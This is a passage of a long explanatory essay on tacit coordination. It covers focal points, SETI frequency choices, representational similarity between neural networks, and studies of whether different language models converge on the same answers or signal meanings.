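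Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, ran two experiments, one in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham, to distinguish between these explanations. They compared what people chose when they could pick anything, what they guessed others would choose when free to pick anything, and what they chose when they had to match a partner. They tested team reasoning against cognitive hierarchy theory, in which players form beliefs about other people's unreflective inclinations and respond to them, much as in Bacharach and Stahl's model.

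The Amsterdam results strongly supported team reasoning, and the Nottingham results supported cognitive hierarchy theory. From these results and questionnaires, Bardsley and colleagues concluded that how people reason depends on the context of the decision. This complicates any general theory of salience, because a player may have to guess how her partner will reason as well as what she will notice. If one player names the most popular island and the other names the town, they fail to match even though they know the same facts about the options.

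Payoffs also affect the kind of reasoning people use. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, studied games with three solutions. Two were interchangeable, and the third was always the best choice for a team. Suppose that matching on A or B pays each player 10, and matching on C pays 9. Players who try for A or B match half the time and earn 5 on average, so a team should choose C. But a player who expects her partner to choose at random among the three should choose A or B, since either earns 10/3 on average and C earns 3. The ten levers of Hu and colleagues, one of which paid less, have a similar structure to these games.

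Faillo and colleagues found that people were less inclined to reason as a team when the team's best option paid less than the others, as C does here, and more inclined to when it divided the rewards more equally. People are therefore least likely to use team reasoning in the kind of game that researchers used to illustrate other-play, even though it would help them there.

### What two strangers would have to share

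For shared salience to work, two strangers must notice the same attributes, have a fair idea of what the other notices, and prefer the same clue when there are several. Convergent representations could help with some of this. If two networks group the same items together, both will represent one animal among nine vehicles as the odd one out. This requires only the broad agreement on categories that even the critics of convergence accept, so it might hold for a vision model and a language model.

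Choosing a typical member of a category is harder. Two players asked to name a bird do best if they agree on which bird is most typical, which depends on structure within the category. Language models share a good deal of this finer structure with each other, but much less of it with vision models.

Representations also contain information relevant to secondary salience. A network that has learned which flowers or cities people mention most often can use this to predict what a partner trained on similar text will say first. The information doesn't have to be true. If both players wrongly believe that Kilimanjaro is the world's highest mountain, they can coordinate on it as well as on Everest. Successful coordination is therefore poor evidence that the players model reality accurately.

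Even identical representations wouldn't guarantee identical frames. Bacharach and Stahl emphasize that a player has to pay attention to an attribute when choosing, not just be able to perceive it. People ignore most of the differences they could detect among ten "identical" bottles. A network's representation likewise limits which distinctions it can draw, but doesn't determine which ones it will use in a given game. Two networks could both encode the grain of the wooden blocks while only one uses it.

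Finer representations can also make coordination harder. In Bacharach and Stahl's model, only players who sort the bottles by shape and ignore everything else tend to choose the hock bottle. When each bottle also has its own colour, fewer players are likely to sort by shape alone. If their share falls from a fifth to a twentieth, the chance that a level-0 player takes the hock bottle drops from 18 to 12 per cent, close to the 10 per cent of a random choice. More capable networks that draw more distinctions might have the same problem, because more options could stand out.

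Frames can also change with experience. Daskalova and Vriend (2021), in *Learning frames*, modelled players who learn which frames to use from the rewards they receive, and found that the model fitted existing data from coordination experiments well. Their analysis suggests that learners face a trade-off between sorting their options coarsely and sorting them finely. Learning could bring two players' frames closer together after some practice with similar games, but strangers who have learned from different games may start with different frames.

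### Strangers who share only physics

The search for signals from other civilizations is an extreme case of coordination between strangers. A civilization that wants to be heard has to choose a radio frequency, and a listener on another planet has to guess it. They share no language or history, but the same laws of physics apply to both. In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed listening at about 1.42 gigahertz, where neutral hydrogen emits radio waves. Hydrogen is the most common element in the universe, and any civilization with radio astronomy should know this frequency. Schelling mentioned the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* as an example of the coordination he described.

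But other frequencies are natural choices too. Hydrogen clouds produce noise at hydrogen's frequency, which is a reason to use a simple multiple of it instead. In the early 1990s, David Blair and colleagues searched nearby stars at π times the hydrogen frequency, about 4.46 gigahertz, because no known natural process would produce a signal there. Others preferred the quiet band between the frequencies of hydrogen and hydroxyl. Hydrogen and hydroxyl combine to make water, so they called it the "water hole", after the places where different animals meet to drink.

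The astronomer Jason Wright proposed another set of candidates in *Planck Frequencies as Schelling Points in SETI* (2020). The speed of light, the gravitational constant and Planck's constant together define a natural unit of frequency that doesn't depend on any particular atom. This unit is about 3 × 10⁴² hertz, far too high for anyone to transmit, so Wright scaled it down by repeatedly multiplying it by the fine-structure constant, a pure number of about 1/137 that measures the strength of electromagnetism. Fifteen multiplications give a radio frequency of about 26.2 gigahertz, and thirteen give orange light. The choice of constants doesn't fully determine the frequency, because a sender who defined the natural unit without the usual factor of 2π would end up at about 164 gigahertz instead.

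Even if a sender and a listener both choose hydrogen's frequency, they can miss each other, because motion shifts the frequency that the listener receives. They also need a common standard of rest, which could be the sender's star, the centre of the galaxy or the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Searches often look for signals only a few hertz wide, but the Sun moves at about 370 kilometres per second relative to that radiation, enough to shift the hydrogen frequency by up to 1.75 million hertz.

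Shared physics still greatly narrows the choice. There are nine billion one-hertz channels between 1 and 10 gigahertz, and two strangers who each picked one at random would almost never match. If they could limit themselves to the same five natural candidates, with the same standard of rest, they would match one time in five. Astronomers can improve these odds by listening to many channels at once, which players with only one choice each can't do.

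The strangers would need to favour the same candidate to do better than one in five with a single choice, and which one they favour may depend more on each civilization's history than on physics. Human astronomers first detected the hydrogen line in 1951, and Cocconi and Morrison made their proposal eight years later, when radio astronomy was still a young field. A civilization that developed its science in a different order could know the same physics and still think of another frequency first.

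## Whether similar representations produce similar choices

Two networks may represent their inputs similarly but make different choices, which would directly undermine the argument from convergence to shared conventions. Networks may also make similar choices while representing their inputs differently, so matching choices are only limited evidence about their representations.

### When identical outputs fix the representation

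Most language models and many image classifiers end in the same kind of calculation. The network turns its input x, such as a stretch of text, into a vector f(x). It also has a vector g(y) for every possible answer y, such as the next word. The probability of answer y is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where the dot is the inner product and the sum runs over all possible answers. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, considered two networks of this kind whose vectors have the same number of coordinates. They proved that if the two give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their representations are the same up to an invertible linear map, such as a rotation or a stretch. Theorists call this an identifiability result, because it establishes how far a model's outputs determine what is inside it.

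The proof is short. Take any two answers, a and b. The sum cancels in the ratio of their probabilities, so the logarithm of that ratio is f(x) · [g(a) − g(b)]. Networks with the same probabilities have the same ratios, and therefore

f(x) · [g(a) − g(b)] = f′(x) · [g′(a) − g′(b)]

for every input. If the vectors have M coordinates, M pairs of answers give M equations. As long as the differences between answer vectors point in M independent directions, the equations can be solved for f′(x) as a fixed linear function of f(x). This takes at least M + 1 possible answers. Language models have plenty, since GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 word fragments and its vectors are far shorter than that.

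The theorem covers only the last layer before the output. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 using a similarity score that ignores linear maps, and found the models much more alike in that layer than in three earlier ones.

CKA and mKNN can miss this kind of sameness, so two networks can make all the same choices and still score low on both measures. For example, the toy vectors of the cat, dog, car and truck can be changed by replacing each (x, y) with (5x − 4y, 5y − 4x). The cat moves from (2, 1) to (6, −3), the dog from (1, 2) to (−3, 6) and the truck from (−1, −2) to (3, −6). An output layer that undoes the change gives the same answers. But the cat's nearest neighbour is now the truck instead of the dog, and between the old and new vectors, mKNN with k = 1 is 0 and CKA is about 0.22.

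### Why nearly identical outputs are not enough

Separately trained networks never match exactly. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee nearly equivalent representations. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as one becomes a worse prediction of the other.

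In their construction, inputs with the same correct answer form a cluster close to that answer's vector. A second network has the same clusters in a different order, each still next to its own answer, so both networks give the same top answer to every input. Making the answer vectors longer shrinks the probabilities of all the other answers towards zero in both networks. In a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the length increased from 3 to 18. The correlation between the two representations, after the best linear fit, never rose above 0.001.

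The two networks differ mainly in how they rank answers that they almost never give. A pair of networks that both answer "heads" nearly every time could differ in the same way, so their perfect record of coordination would be little evidence of whether they had converged.

Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar when they twice trained an image classifier with two-coordinate representations on the same ten kinds of object. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other between the cars and the horses, although both runs did about equally well on test images. This illustrates the point less strictly than the theorem does, because the two runs' probabilities were not especially close (the divergence was about 1.1). In experiments on simulated data, wider networks learned more similar representations, so the problem may be less serious in large models.

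A stricter kind of closeness, measured on logits, does guarantee similar representations. Logits are the raw scores f(x) · g(y) that a network converts into probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) proved in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that if two networks' logits are close enough for all answers, including the unlikely ones, their representations must be close to linearly related. A small divergence gives a similar guarantee only if every answer has at least some minimum probability τ. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. For τ = 0.001 that factor is about 190,000, which makes the guarantee useless in practice.

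In one experiment, "student" networks learned to copy either the probabilities or the logits of a "teacher" that could identify birds and also encoded features such as crest colour. Students that copied the probabilities identified the birds well, but a linear readout could recover the features from their representations only slightly more often than chance. Students that copied the logits kept far more of this information.

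### One representation, two output layers

Matching representations do not guarantee similar outputs. Suppose two networks have the same input representations f(x), but one network's answer vectors are the negatives of the other's. Exact linear maps relate both their input representations and their answer vectors, but the first network's most likely answer is the second's least likely.

The toy example shows the same thing in a choice between items. The truck is at (−1, −3), the position that makes every item identifiable from the kernel, so symmetry is not an obstacle. Two networks have exactly this representation, and each picks the item with the highest score. One network's output layer, P, scores each item by its first coordinate, and the other's, Q, uses the negative of the second coordinate.

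| Item | Shared representation | Score from P | Score from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| dog | (1, 2) | 1 | −2 |
| car | (−2, −1) | −2 | 1 |
| truck | (−1, −3) | −1 | 3 |

The network with layer P always picks the cat and the network with layer Q always picks the truck, so their choices never match, even though every alignment score between their representations is perfect.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied two-layer linear networks, for which they could describe every solution to a task exactly. They found that the same function can arise from very different hidden representations, and that the same hidden representation can support different functions. They arranged one network's hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant without changing its outputs. They also turned the hidden activity of a nonlinear network that recognizes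 handwritten digits into a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted labels for the training images.

Training doesn't normally produce arbitrary hidden representations, so something must limit which ones networks learn. Braun and colleagues showed that in linear networks, robustness to small random errors in the weights is enough to do this, while robustness to noisy inputs and good performance on new data are not. Errors in the weights do the least damage when the hidden vectors and the output weights are both small, and the solutions that keep them smallest all have the same kernel, which the training data determine completely. Since common training methods favour small weights, this may be one reason that separately trained networks converge.

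This kernel, however, doesn't encode arbitrary conventions. In Braun and colleagues' formula, the only property of the correct outputs that affects it is how similar the outputs for different inputs are to one another. Exchanging two outputs throughout the training data doesn't change those similarities. Suppose one network learns to steer left whenever it meets another car, and a second learns from the same data with "left" and "right" exchanged. In this setting, the two would have exactly the same kernel but would crash every time they met. So even the pressure that best explains convergence would not determine which convention a network learns.

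### Sixteen language models on 800 problems

These results show what is possible, but trained language models might still behave more regularly. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models from eight families on 800 problems, 200 each on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. Their main analysis covers 14 of the models (91 pairs), and the other two, which are the largest, serve as a check on scale. They recorded each model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it began answering, and computed CKA across the problems. They also divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict from the activations whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 in the layers before this point and 0.274 after it.

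The models were also more alike on the 201 hard problems, which at most four of the 14 solved, than on the 224 easy ones, which at least ten solved (0.897 against 0.830). When Usama and Chang divided the problems separately for each pair of models, CKA was higher on those the two answered differently (0.951) than on those they answered alike (0.906). Mathematics reversed the pattern for difficulty, with a lower CKA on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways, while other subjects allow several methods. They conclude that language models share a way of encoding a problem but not a way of reasoning about it.

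The drop in CKA between earlier and later layers is the more reliable finding. Both figures come from the same models and problems, so the number of problems can't explain it. But a low CKA in the later layers does not show that the models would choose differently, because a linear map can lower CKA without changing any answers if the output layer undoes it. The GPT-2 models were most alike in their last layer when measured with a score that such maps don't affect, although they also had more in common to begin with. Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in a separate analysis, but do not explain how this fits with 0.274.

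The comparisons between groups of problems are less reliable, because wide layers inflate uncorrected CKA when inputs are few. The difficulty groups contain about 200 problems each, while the vectors have thousands of coordinates. For 3,000 units of pure noise and 200 problems, the formula d/(n + d) gives an expected CKA of 0.94. The real baseline is lower, but Usama and Chang did not estimate it by shuffling.

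This could account for the result on matching answers. If a pair gave the same answer to 500 problems and different answers to the other 300, pure noise would score 0.86 on the first group and 0.91 on the second, a gap about as large as the one Usama and Chang found. They do not report the sizes of these groups, which vary from pair to pair. If most pairs disagreed more often than they agreed, the bias would go the other way.

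The pattern for difficulty has better support, because the two groups are similar in size and a nearest-neighbour score, which width doesn't inflate, was also higher on the hard problems (0.645 against 0.584). However, the effect depends heavily on the subject. CKA was higher on hard problems by 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions and 0.007 for everyday situations, but lower by 0.122 in mathematics, which gives an average difference of about 0.02. Untrained networks were also more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), so a high score in this study need not reflect anything the models had learned.

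Usama and Chang also tested whether the models use the information they share. They trained a classifier to predict from one model's activations whether its answer would be correct, then applied it to another model. It was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions in the activations that carried this information changed only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of the models' answers, depending on the problems tested. Some of the information two models share may therefore have little effect on their answers. However, the test could remove only information encoded linearly, and the models may use the same information in another form.

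### Moving a state from one model to another

A more direct test is to put an internal state from one model into another and see whether the second model's output changes. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, posted in August, tried this with small open models, first training a translator from one model's middle layer to another's. When the translator was given the first model's state for a new question, its output was closest to the second model's own state for that question 45 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance. This held for all three pairings of Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. Translation to FLAN-T5, which has a different design, worked no better than chance.

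Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the translated state into the receiving model while it completed the prompt "Answer:", and checked whether the resulting text was closer to the original question than to 19 others. The text was closer to the original in 7 of 30 trials from Qwen2 to Phi-3, compared with none when the inserted state came from an unrelated question. It was never closer in either pairing with Mistral as the receiver, although translation into Mistral's states had worked just as well. A good match between representations therefore didn't predict an effect on behaviour.

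Even the successful transfers rarely produced the right answer. For example, the state for a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle led to text about the number of legs animals have. Some of the general subject evidently carried over, but two players who share only a question's general subject would often name different things.

The positive result is barely statistically significant, and the failures may have technical causes, such as inserting the state at the wrong layer. Murphy and Brostow had more success when they made a model report an elephant in a photograph of a dog. But they transferred directions defined by their effect on the output, while Cárdenas Piepereit transferred whatever the middle layer contained.

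### Alignment and cooperation in the same pairs

Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, measured both alignment and joint success in the same pairs of models. They tested 23 open language models in 276 pairs, including each model paired with itself. They computed each pair's CKA on a thousand Wikipedia passages, then had the pairs play four games that reward cooperation.

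One of these games comes close to a test of shared salience. The first model picks a word beginning with a given letter and gives a one-word hint, and the second guesses the word. In one round, a model chose "moon" and gave the hint "night", and its partner guessed "midnight". Correct guesses rose by about 66 per cent from the least similar pairs to the most similar, after allowing for each model's overall skill. More similar pairs also earned more when they contributed to a common fund and when they divided a dollar. The effect was small in a game where each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average of both players' numbers. That game has a single solution, zero, which a player can find without knowing anything about its partner.

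Across the games, representational similarity predicted success better than whether the two models were identical, belonged to the same family, split text into the same units or differed in size. Similarity in the first third of the layers mattered most, which Potter and colleagues take as a sign that the models benefit from a shared grounding in word meanings. This fits Usama and Chang's account, in which models encode problems alike and diverge later. It also suggests that early agreement may be enough for some kinds of coordination.

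The evidence is correlational, however. Models that learned from much of the same text would have both similar representations and similar associations between words, and Potter and colleagues could not measure how much training text two models shared. Their CKA scores were also uncorrected. The lowest score, 0.106, was between two sizes of Gemma 3, which are unlikely to be the least similar pair in any ordinary sense.

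The choice of inputs may also matter. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024) found that on single-domain datasets, similarity between models was closely related to differences in their performance. The relation varied widely on mixed datasets and was consistently weak on specialized ones. Potter and colleagues, by contrast, found much the same effects whether they measured similarity on encyclopedia text, mathematics problems or questions about common misconceptions.

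None of the four games requires players to choose between interchangeable options or to give a new signal a meaning. A hint such as "night" already has associations that both models learned from text. Dividing the dollar comes closest to a choice among equally workable conventions, since any two claims that add up to a dollar succeed. But an equal split stands out, and the players had five rounds to find it and saw each other's claims and reasons after every round.

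## Whether different models name the same thing when any answer will do

In Potter and colleagues' word-guessing game, one player could help the other with a hint. In November 2025, Ballestero and colleagues gave 16 language models and 301 people similar tasks without hints. They compared only the answers, so their results show how often models make the same choice but not whether similar representations cause the agreement.

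### Picking, matching and differing

The players answered 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour, a flower, a positive number or a letter. One group of people could give any valid answer, another had to give the same answer as a randomly chosen partner, and the rest had to give a different answer from their partner's. The models received the same three instructions, but were told that their partner was another language model. Each model answered every question 50 times under each instruction, with no memory of its earlier answers, for a total of 28,800 answers.

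To see how the agreement rate works, suppose that two models each name a flower ten times.

| Flower | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| rose | 8 | 5 |
| sunflower | 2 | 4 |
| tulip | 0 | 1 |

An answer from A matches an answer from B with probability

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.48.

For two copies of A, the rate is the chance that two different answers from A's ten are the same:

(8/10) × (7/9) + (2/10) × (1/9) ≈ 0.64.

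The same calculation for two copies of B gives 0.36. B therefore matches A more often than it matches its own copies, because A usually gives B's most common answer. An inconsistent model can coordinate fairly well if its partner is consistent.

Averaged over the 12 questions, the agreement rates were as follows:

| | Any answer | Same answer | Different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
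| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Different models gave the same answer more often when they had no reason to match (37 per cent) than people did when they were trying to match (31 per cent). Ballestero and colleagues also had each model list 100 valid answers, or every valid answer for letters and months, and choose one from its list at random. Different models then agreed 4 per cent of the time. Truly random choices from such lists would agree less than 2 per cent of the time, so some of the remaining agreement probably reflects shared preferences.

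The models' similarity hurt them when they had to give different answers, because many looked for an unusual answer and chose the same one. When they had to name a letter that their partner wouldn't, they chose q about a third of the time.

The instructions affected some models much more than others. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 61 per cent of the time when picking freely, 85 per cent when told to match and 12 per cent when told to differ. Copies of Gemma 3 agreed 92 or 93 per cent of the time whatever the instruction. Three models matched their own copies slightly less often when told to match than when picking freely, including Claude Sonnet 4, which fell from 89 to 79 per cent.

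### When models abandon their usual answer

The models' answers to the question about numbers are evidence that they use a strategy to match, rather than matching only because they have the same favourite answers. When any positive number would do, their most common answer was 7, at 37.2 per cent, and only 5.8 per cent of answers were 1. When they had to match, 78.8 per cent were 1.

Models answering from habit would have stayed at 7, and so would models using secondary salience, if they correctly predicted their partner's habit. Choosing 1 fits a search for a simple rule, which is how Schelling explained why people choose it. The models may also have learned to choose 1 from text that discusses this game. The people in the experiment chose 1 less often than the models did, with 22 per cent choosing 1 and 33 per cent choosing 2.

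The models agreed less on other questions. The table below shows estimates of how often two answers drawn from the pooled answers of all 16 models would match, based on the five most common answers to each question. Including rarer answers would raise each estimate by at most a couple of percentage points.

| Question | Top answer when picking | Top answer when matching | Match rate when picking | Match rate when matching |
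|---|---|---|---|---|
| car maker | Toyota | Toyota | 85% | 96% |
| flower | rose | rose | 52% | 88% |
| number | 7 | 1 | 26% | 64% |
| letter | a | e | 13% | 47% |
| city | Tokyo | Paris | 36% | 37% |
| athlete | LeBron James | LeBron James | 48% | 29% |
| disease | diabetes | influenza | 19% | 20% |

Match rates averaged 53 per cent, ranging from near-certain agreement on cars to one match in five on diseases. With letters, two good rules compete, and the models split almost evenly between e, the most common letter in English text (50 per cent), and a, the first in the alphabet (46 per cent). When trying to match on cities, the models switched from Tokyo to Paris and New York but matched no more often. With athletes, trying to match made a match less likely, because many models switched from LeBron James to Lionel Messi, Cristiano Ronaldo or Michael Jordan. They may have been using different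 criteria for fame.

The instructions to match included a request to think thoroughly, which the instructions for free picking did not, so some of the change could come from the extra thought. But the instructions to differ included the same request, and agreement fell sharply, so the goal itself must have mattered.

Ballestero and colleagues also had another model classify the reasoning that many of the models wrote out. Models reasoned about what a partner would think of, or which answer was a natural focal point, 68 percentage points more often when they had to match than when they picked freely. Agreement between copies rose by only 14 points, which can happen because two players may both look for a focal point and find different ones.

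Pairs of models that agreed more when picking freely also agreed more when told to match, so shared habits still affect agreement when models try to coordinate. This correlation may partly reflect how consistent each model is, because a model whose answers vary widely will tend to lower the agreement of every pair it belongs to under both instructions. DeepSeek-8B, for example, had the lowest rate of matching its own copies when told to match, and was also among the least consistent models when picking freely.

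Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy, or a person, had little effect on how often copies gave the same answer. Both changes were under two percentage points, and neither was statistically significant. Giving the models invented personas, based on the age, occupation and other characteristics of the human participants, made different models worse at giving the same answer and no better at giving different ones.

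### Choosing from a list

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions rather than open ones, so the models did not have to think of the options themselves. The questions were those Bardsley and colleagues had used in Amsterdam and Nottingham, 14 from each city. Aharon and colleagues asked each question 90 times, 30 in each of three random orders. Their score is the agreement rate multiplied by the number of options, so with five options, random choice scores 1 and perfect agreement scores 5.

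The table gives average scores for people and for two families of models, with the answers of each family pooled.

| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, picking | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, matching | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, picking | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, matching | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People were close to chance when they simply picked, and improved a great deal when they had to match. The models started much higher and gained little. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, the models kept up with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. (They write that people also stayed ahead of single families in Nottingham, although the Llama figure in their table is higher.)

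The models relied heavily on the order of the list, often choosing the first option and explaining that another language model would probably do the same. This rule works if both players see the options in the same order, but it can fail if they don't. Using only three orders made the rule look better than it would be between strangers. Two runs had about a one-in-three chance of sharing an order, and even in different orders the same option would sometimes come first. If the score pools all 90 runs, a model that always took the first of five options would therefore match itself about 46 per cent of the time and score 2.3, which is higher than people's average in Nottingham.

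Models do not always favour the same position when choosing between two options. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), all five models tested leaned toward whichever of two people's names came first, but with fictional cities, GPT-5 Mini chose the first only 39 per cent of the time.

Aharon and colleagues also sorted the answers by the kind of feature that made them stand out. In Nottingham, GPT-oss-120B concentrated on central options, those in the middle of some range, while people used a wider variety of cues. Several questions show how the two diverged:

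- **Times of the week:** people trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night over options such as Monday morning and Friday lunchtime. The models split mainly between two answers.
- **Places:** given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people mostly chose Florida. The models tended to take the first on the list.
- **Years:** given 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.
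- **Prizes:** people agreed on winning money, with a score of 4.33 out of 5. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.8 they scored when they were not trying to match.

More reasoning did not clearly help models match. When Aharon and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-oss-120B, its explanations got longer but often ended with an arbitrary choice, such as the first option, and its scores sometimes fell. This agrees with Ballestero and colleagues' finding that models designed to reason at length were about as good as other models at matching answers, and better at giving different ones. A longer search, like finer representations, may turn up more options that stand out.

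A prompt about culture did help. For the Nottingham questions, it told a model that it was from Nottingham, that its partner was a person from Nottingham, and that it should choose what they would both like as people from that city. With this prompt, nearly all the models' answers to the question about times of the week were Saturday night, and the score on that question rose to 4.74. The seven pooled models overtook people on the Nottingham questions as a whole.

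However, this prompt changed several things at once. It replaced the language model partner with a human one and gave both players the same identity and the same criterion, whereas strangers would have to arrive at a criterion by themselves. The prompt also produced some odd choices. With high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 from the list of years because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year.

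Another prompt recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others. On the question about places, the models then almost always chose Ontario, the only option outside the United States. When they had to match, they scored 2.86, almost the same as people's 2.88. But people had agreed on Florida, so a person and a model would usually have failed to match. Mixing GPT-oss-120B's ordinary answers with people's lowered the average score in Nottingham by 0.87 compared with people alone. With the culture prompt, the loss was 0.49.

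Models and people coordinated better when a shared board suggested a simple rule to both. In another of Aharon and colleagues' games, two players divide discs on a grid without communicating. If they agree on who gets a disc, that player receives its value, and if they disagree, both are penalized. People paired with each other earned about 51 points combined over ten games. When GPT-oss-120B's choices replaced one player's, the total was about 61, close to the 66 for a program that gave every disc to the nearer player. This supports the idea that models can coordinate with people when one cue is obvious to both, but the game is easier than naming a city because distance suggests who should get each disc.

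### Similar text and the same idea

People usually ask models for paragraphs rather than single words. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether longer answers converge too. They took 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 responses to each from more than 70 models. They turned each response into a vector and measured how similar two responses were by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

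Responses from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 for 79 per cent of the requests. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Some pairs shared whole phrases. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto word for word, although both came from the same company. When 25 models wrote a metaphor about time, Jiang and colleagues saw two main groups in a plot of the responses, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

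These scores look very high compared with around 0.1 for responses to unrelated requests. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request will be fairly similar because they share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. For a stricter comparison, they used pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs had a similarity above about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per cent exceeded 0.8. A score of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two models' responses express the same idea.

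Some convergence remained under this test. In Jiang and colleagues' data, pairs of responses to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also used a model to label what each metaphor compared time to. Among responses from 43 of the original models, 90 per cent mentioned a river. There were many other answers, but each was rare, and only 3 per cent of responses mentioned weaving.

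This count is more informative about coordination than the similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected responses from 15 newer models, and 85 per cent of the responses that used a single metaphor used the river. Two of those single-metaphor responses picked at random would match at least 72 per cent of the time, although nobody had asked the models to match. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Without human answers to the same request, nobody can say whether the models agree on the river more than people do.

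A later study, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026), compares models with people on 390 other requests in 13 languages, which several volunteers had already answered. The average similarity was 0.657 between answers from two people, 0.750 between answers from two different models and 0.857 between two answers from the same model. Different models' answers were more alike than different people's, but the gap was less than half as large as the gap between people and a single model. The exception was Basque, where people's answers were more alike than different models' answers.

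The human baseline has only about three answers per request, and the models' answers were about four times as long as people's. Cutting all answers to 500 characters barely changed the result for single models, but Davey and colleagues do not report that check for pairs of different models.

### How far 53 per cent is from a convention

Different models matched 53 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent when they chose at random from their own lists. This is strong evidence that models from different companies often find the same answers salient. But this level of agreement would be very unreliable as a convention, because the models would fail to match nearly half the time. In Lewis's terms, a model could not expect nearly all the others to conform.

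Larger groups would do worse. Given the shares of answers that Ballestero and colleagues report, two models trying to name the same city would match about 37 per cent of the time, and three would all match about 17 per cent of the time. Even for numbers, where the models have a clear favourite, the rate drops from 64 to 49 per cent. Players who can see each other's choices and try again would do better, as in the repeated lever game.

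The 53 per cent figure also depends on everyone using the same names. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), 105 models asked for a tree named the oak in 95 per cent of their answers, but the request was in English. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports that models asked in 44 languages to pick a word had a usual answer in each language, but "serendipity" was the most common answer only in English. Likewise, the letter e would be a poor choice for two models answering in Russian.

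Models have much less basis for choosing the same name when the names have no history. The five models in *Bouba Beats Kiki* all preferred invented city names with soft sounds, which won a little over 57 per cent of comparisons. If two models each independently chose the softer of two names 57 per cent of the time, they would match 51 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

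In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, all the models could use the ordinary English names. When the models were trying to coordinate on a month, for example, two answers matched roughly 30 per cent of the time, mostly because half the answers were January. If the names were replaced with 12 identical tiles, shuffled separately for each player, the models would match one time in 12.

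## Whether different models give an arbitrary signal the same meaning

Language models learn how the word "rose" is used from their training text, but a light that somebody can switch on to report which animal is behind a wall has no established meaning. The sender and the receiver must each give it one without agreeing on it beforehand. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different language models give such a signal the same meaning.

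### The cat, the dog and the light

In their simplest game, Cat and Dog, Alice sees either a cat or a dog. Bob is behind a wall and can't see it. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, with no loss of points either way. She can also remove the wall, which loses 5 points, or end the game at once. Bob then names the animal or declines to guess. The players share all points.

| What happens | Joint score |
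|---|---|
| Alice uses the light and Bob reads it as she meant | 10 |
| Alice uses the light and Bob reads it the other way | −10 |
| Alice uses the light and Bob declines to guess | 0.5 |
| Alice removes the wall and Bob names the animal he sees | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| Alice ends the game | 1 |

"Light on" can mean the cat or the dog, and the two codes work equally well. Suppose that Bob always guesses, and that he shares Alice's code with probability p. Using the light then earns on average

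10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10,

which beats the safe 5 only if p is above 0.75. Strangers who each pick a code by tossing a coin have p = 0.5 and average 0. Even with familiar names to choose from, the models in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment matched that often on only some questions.

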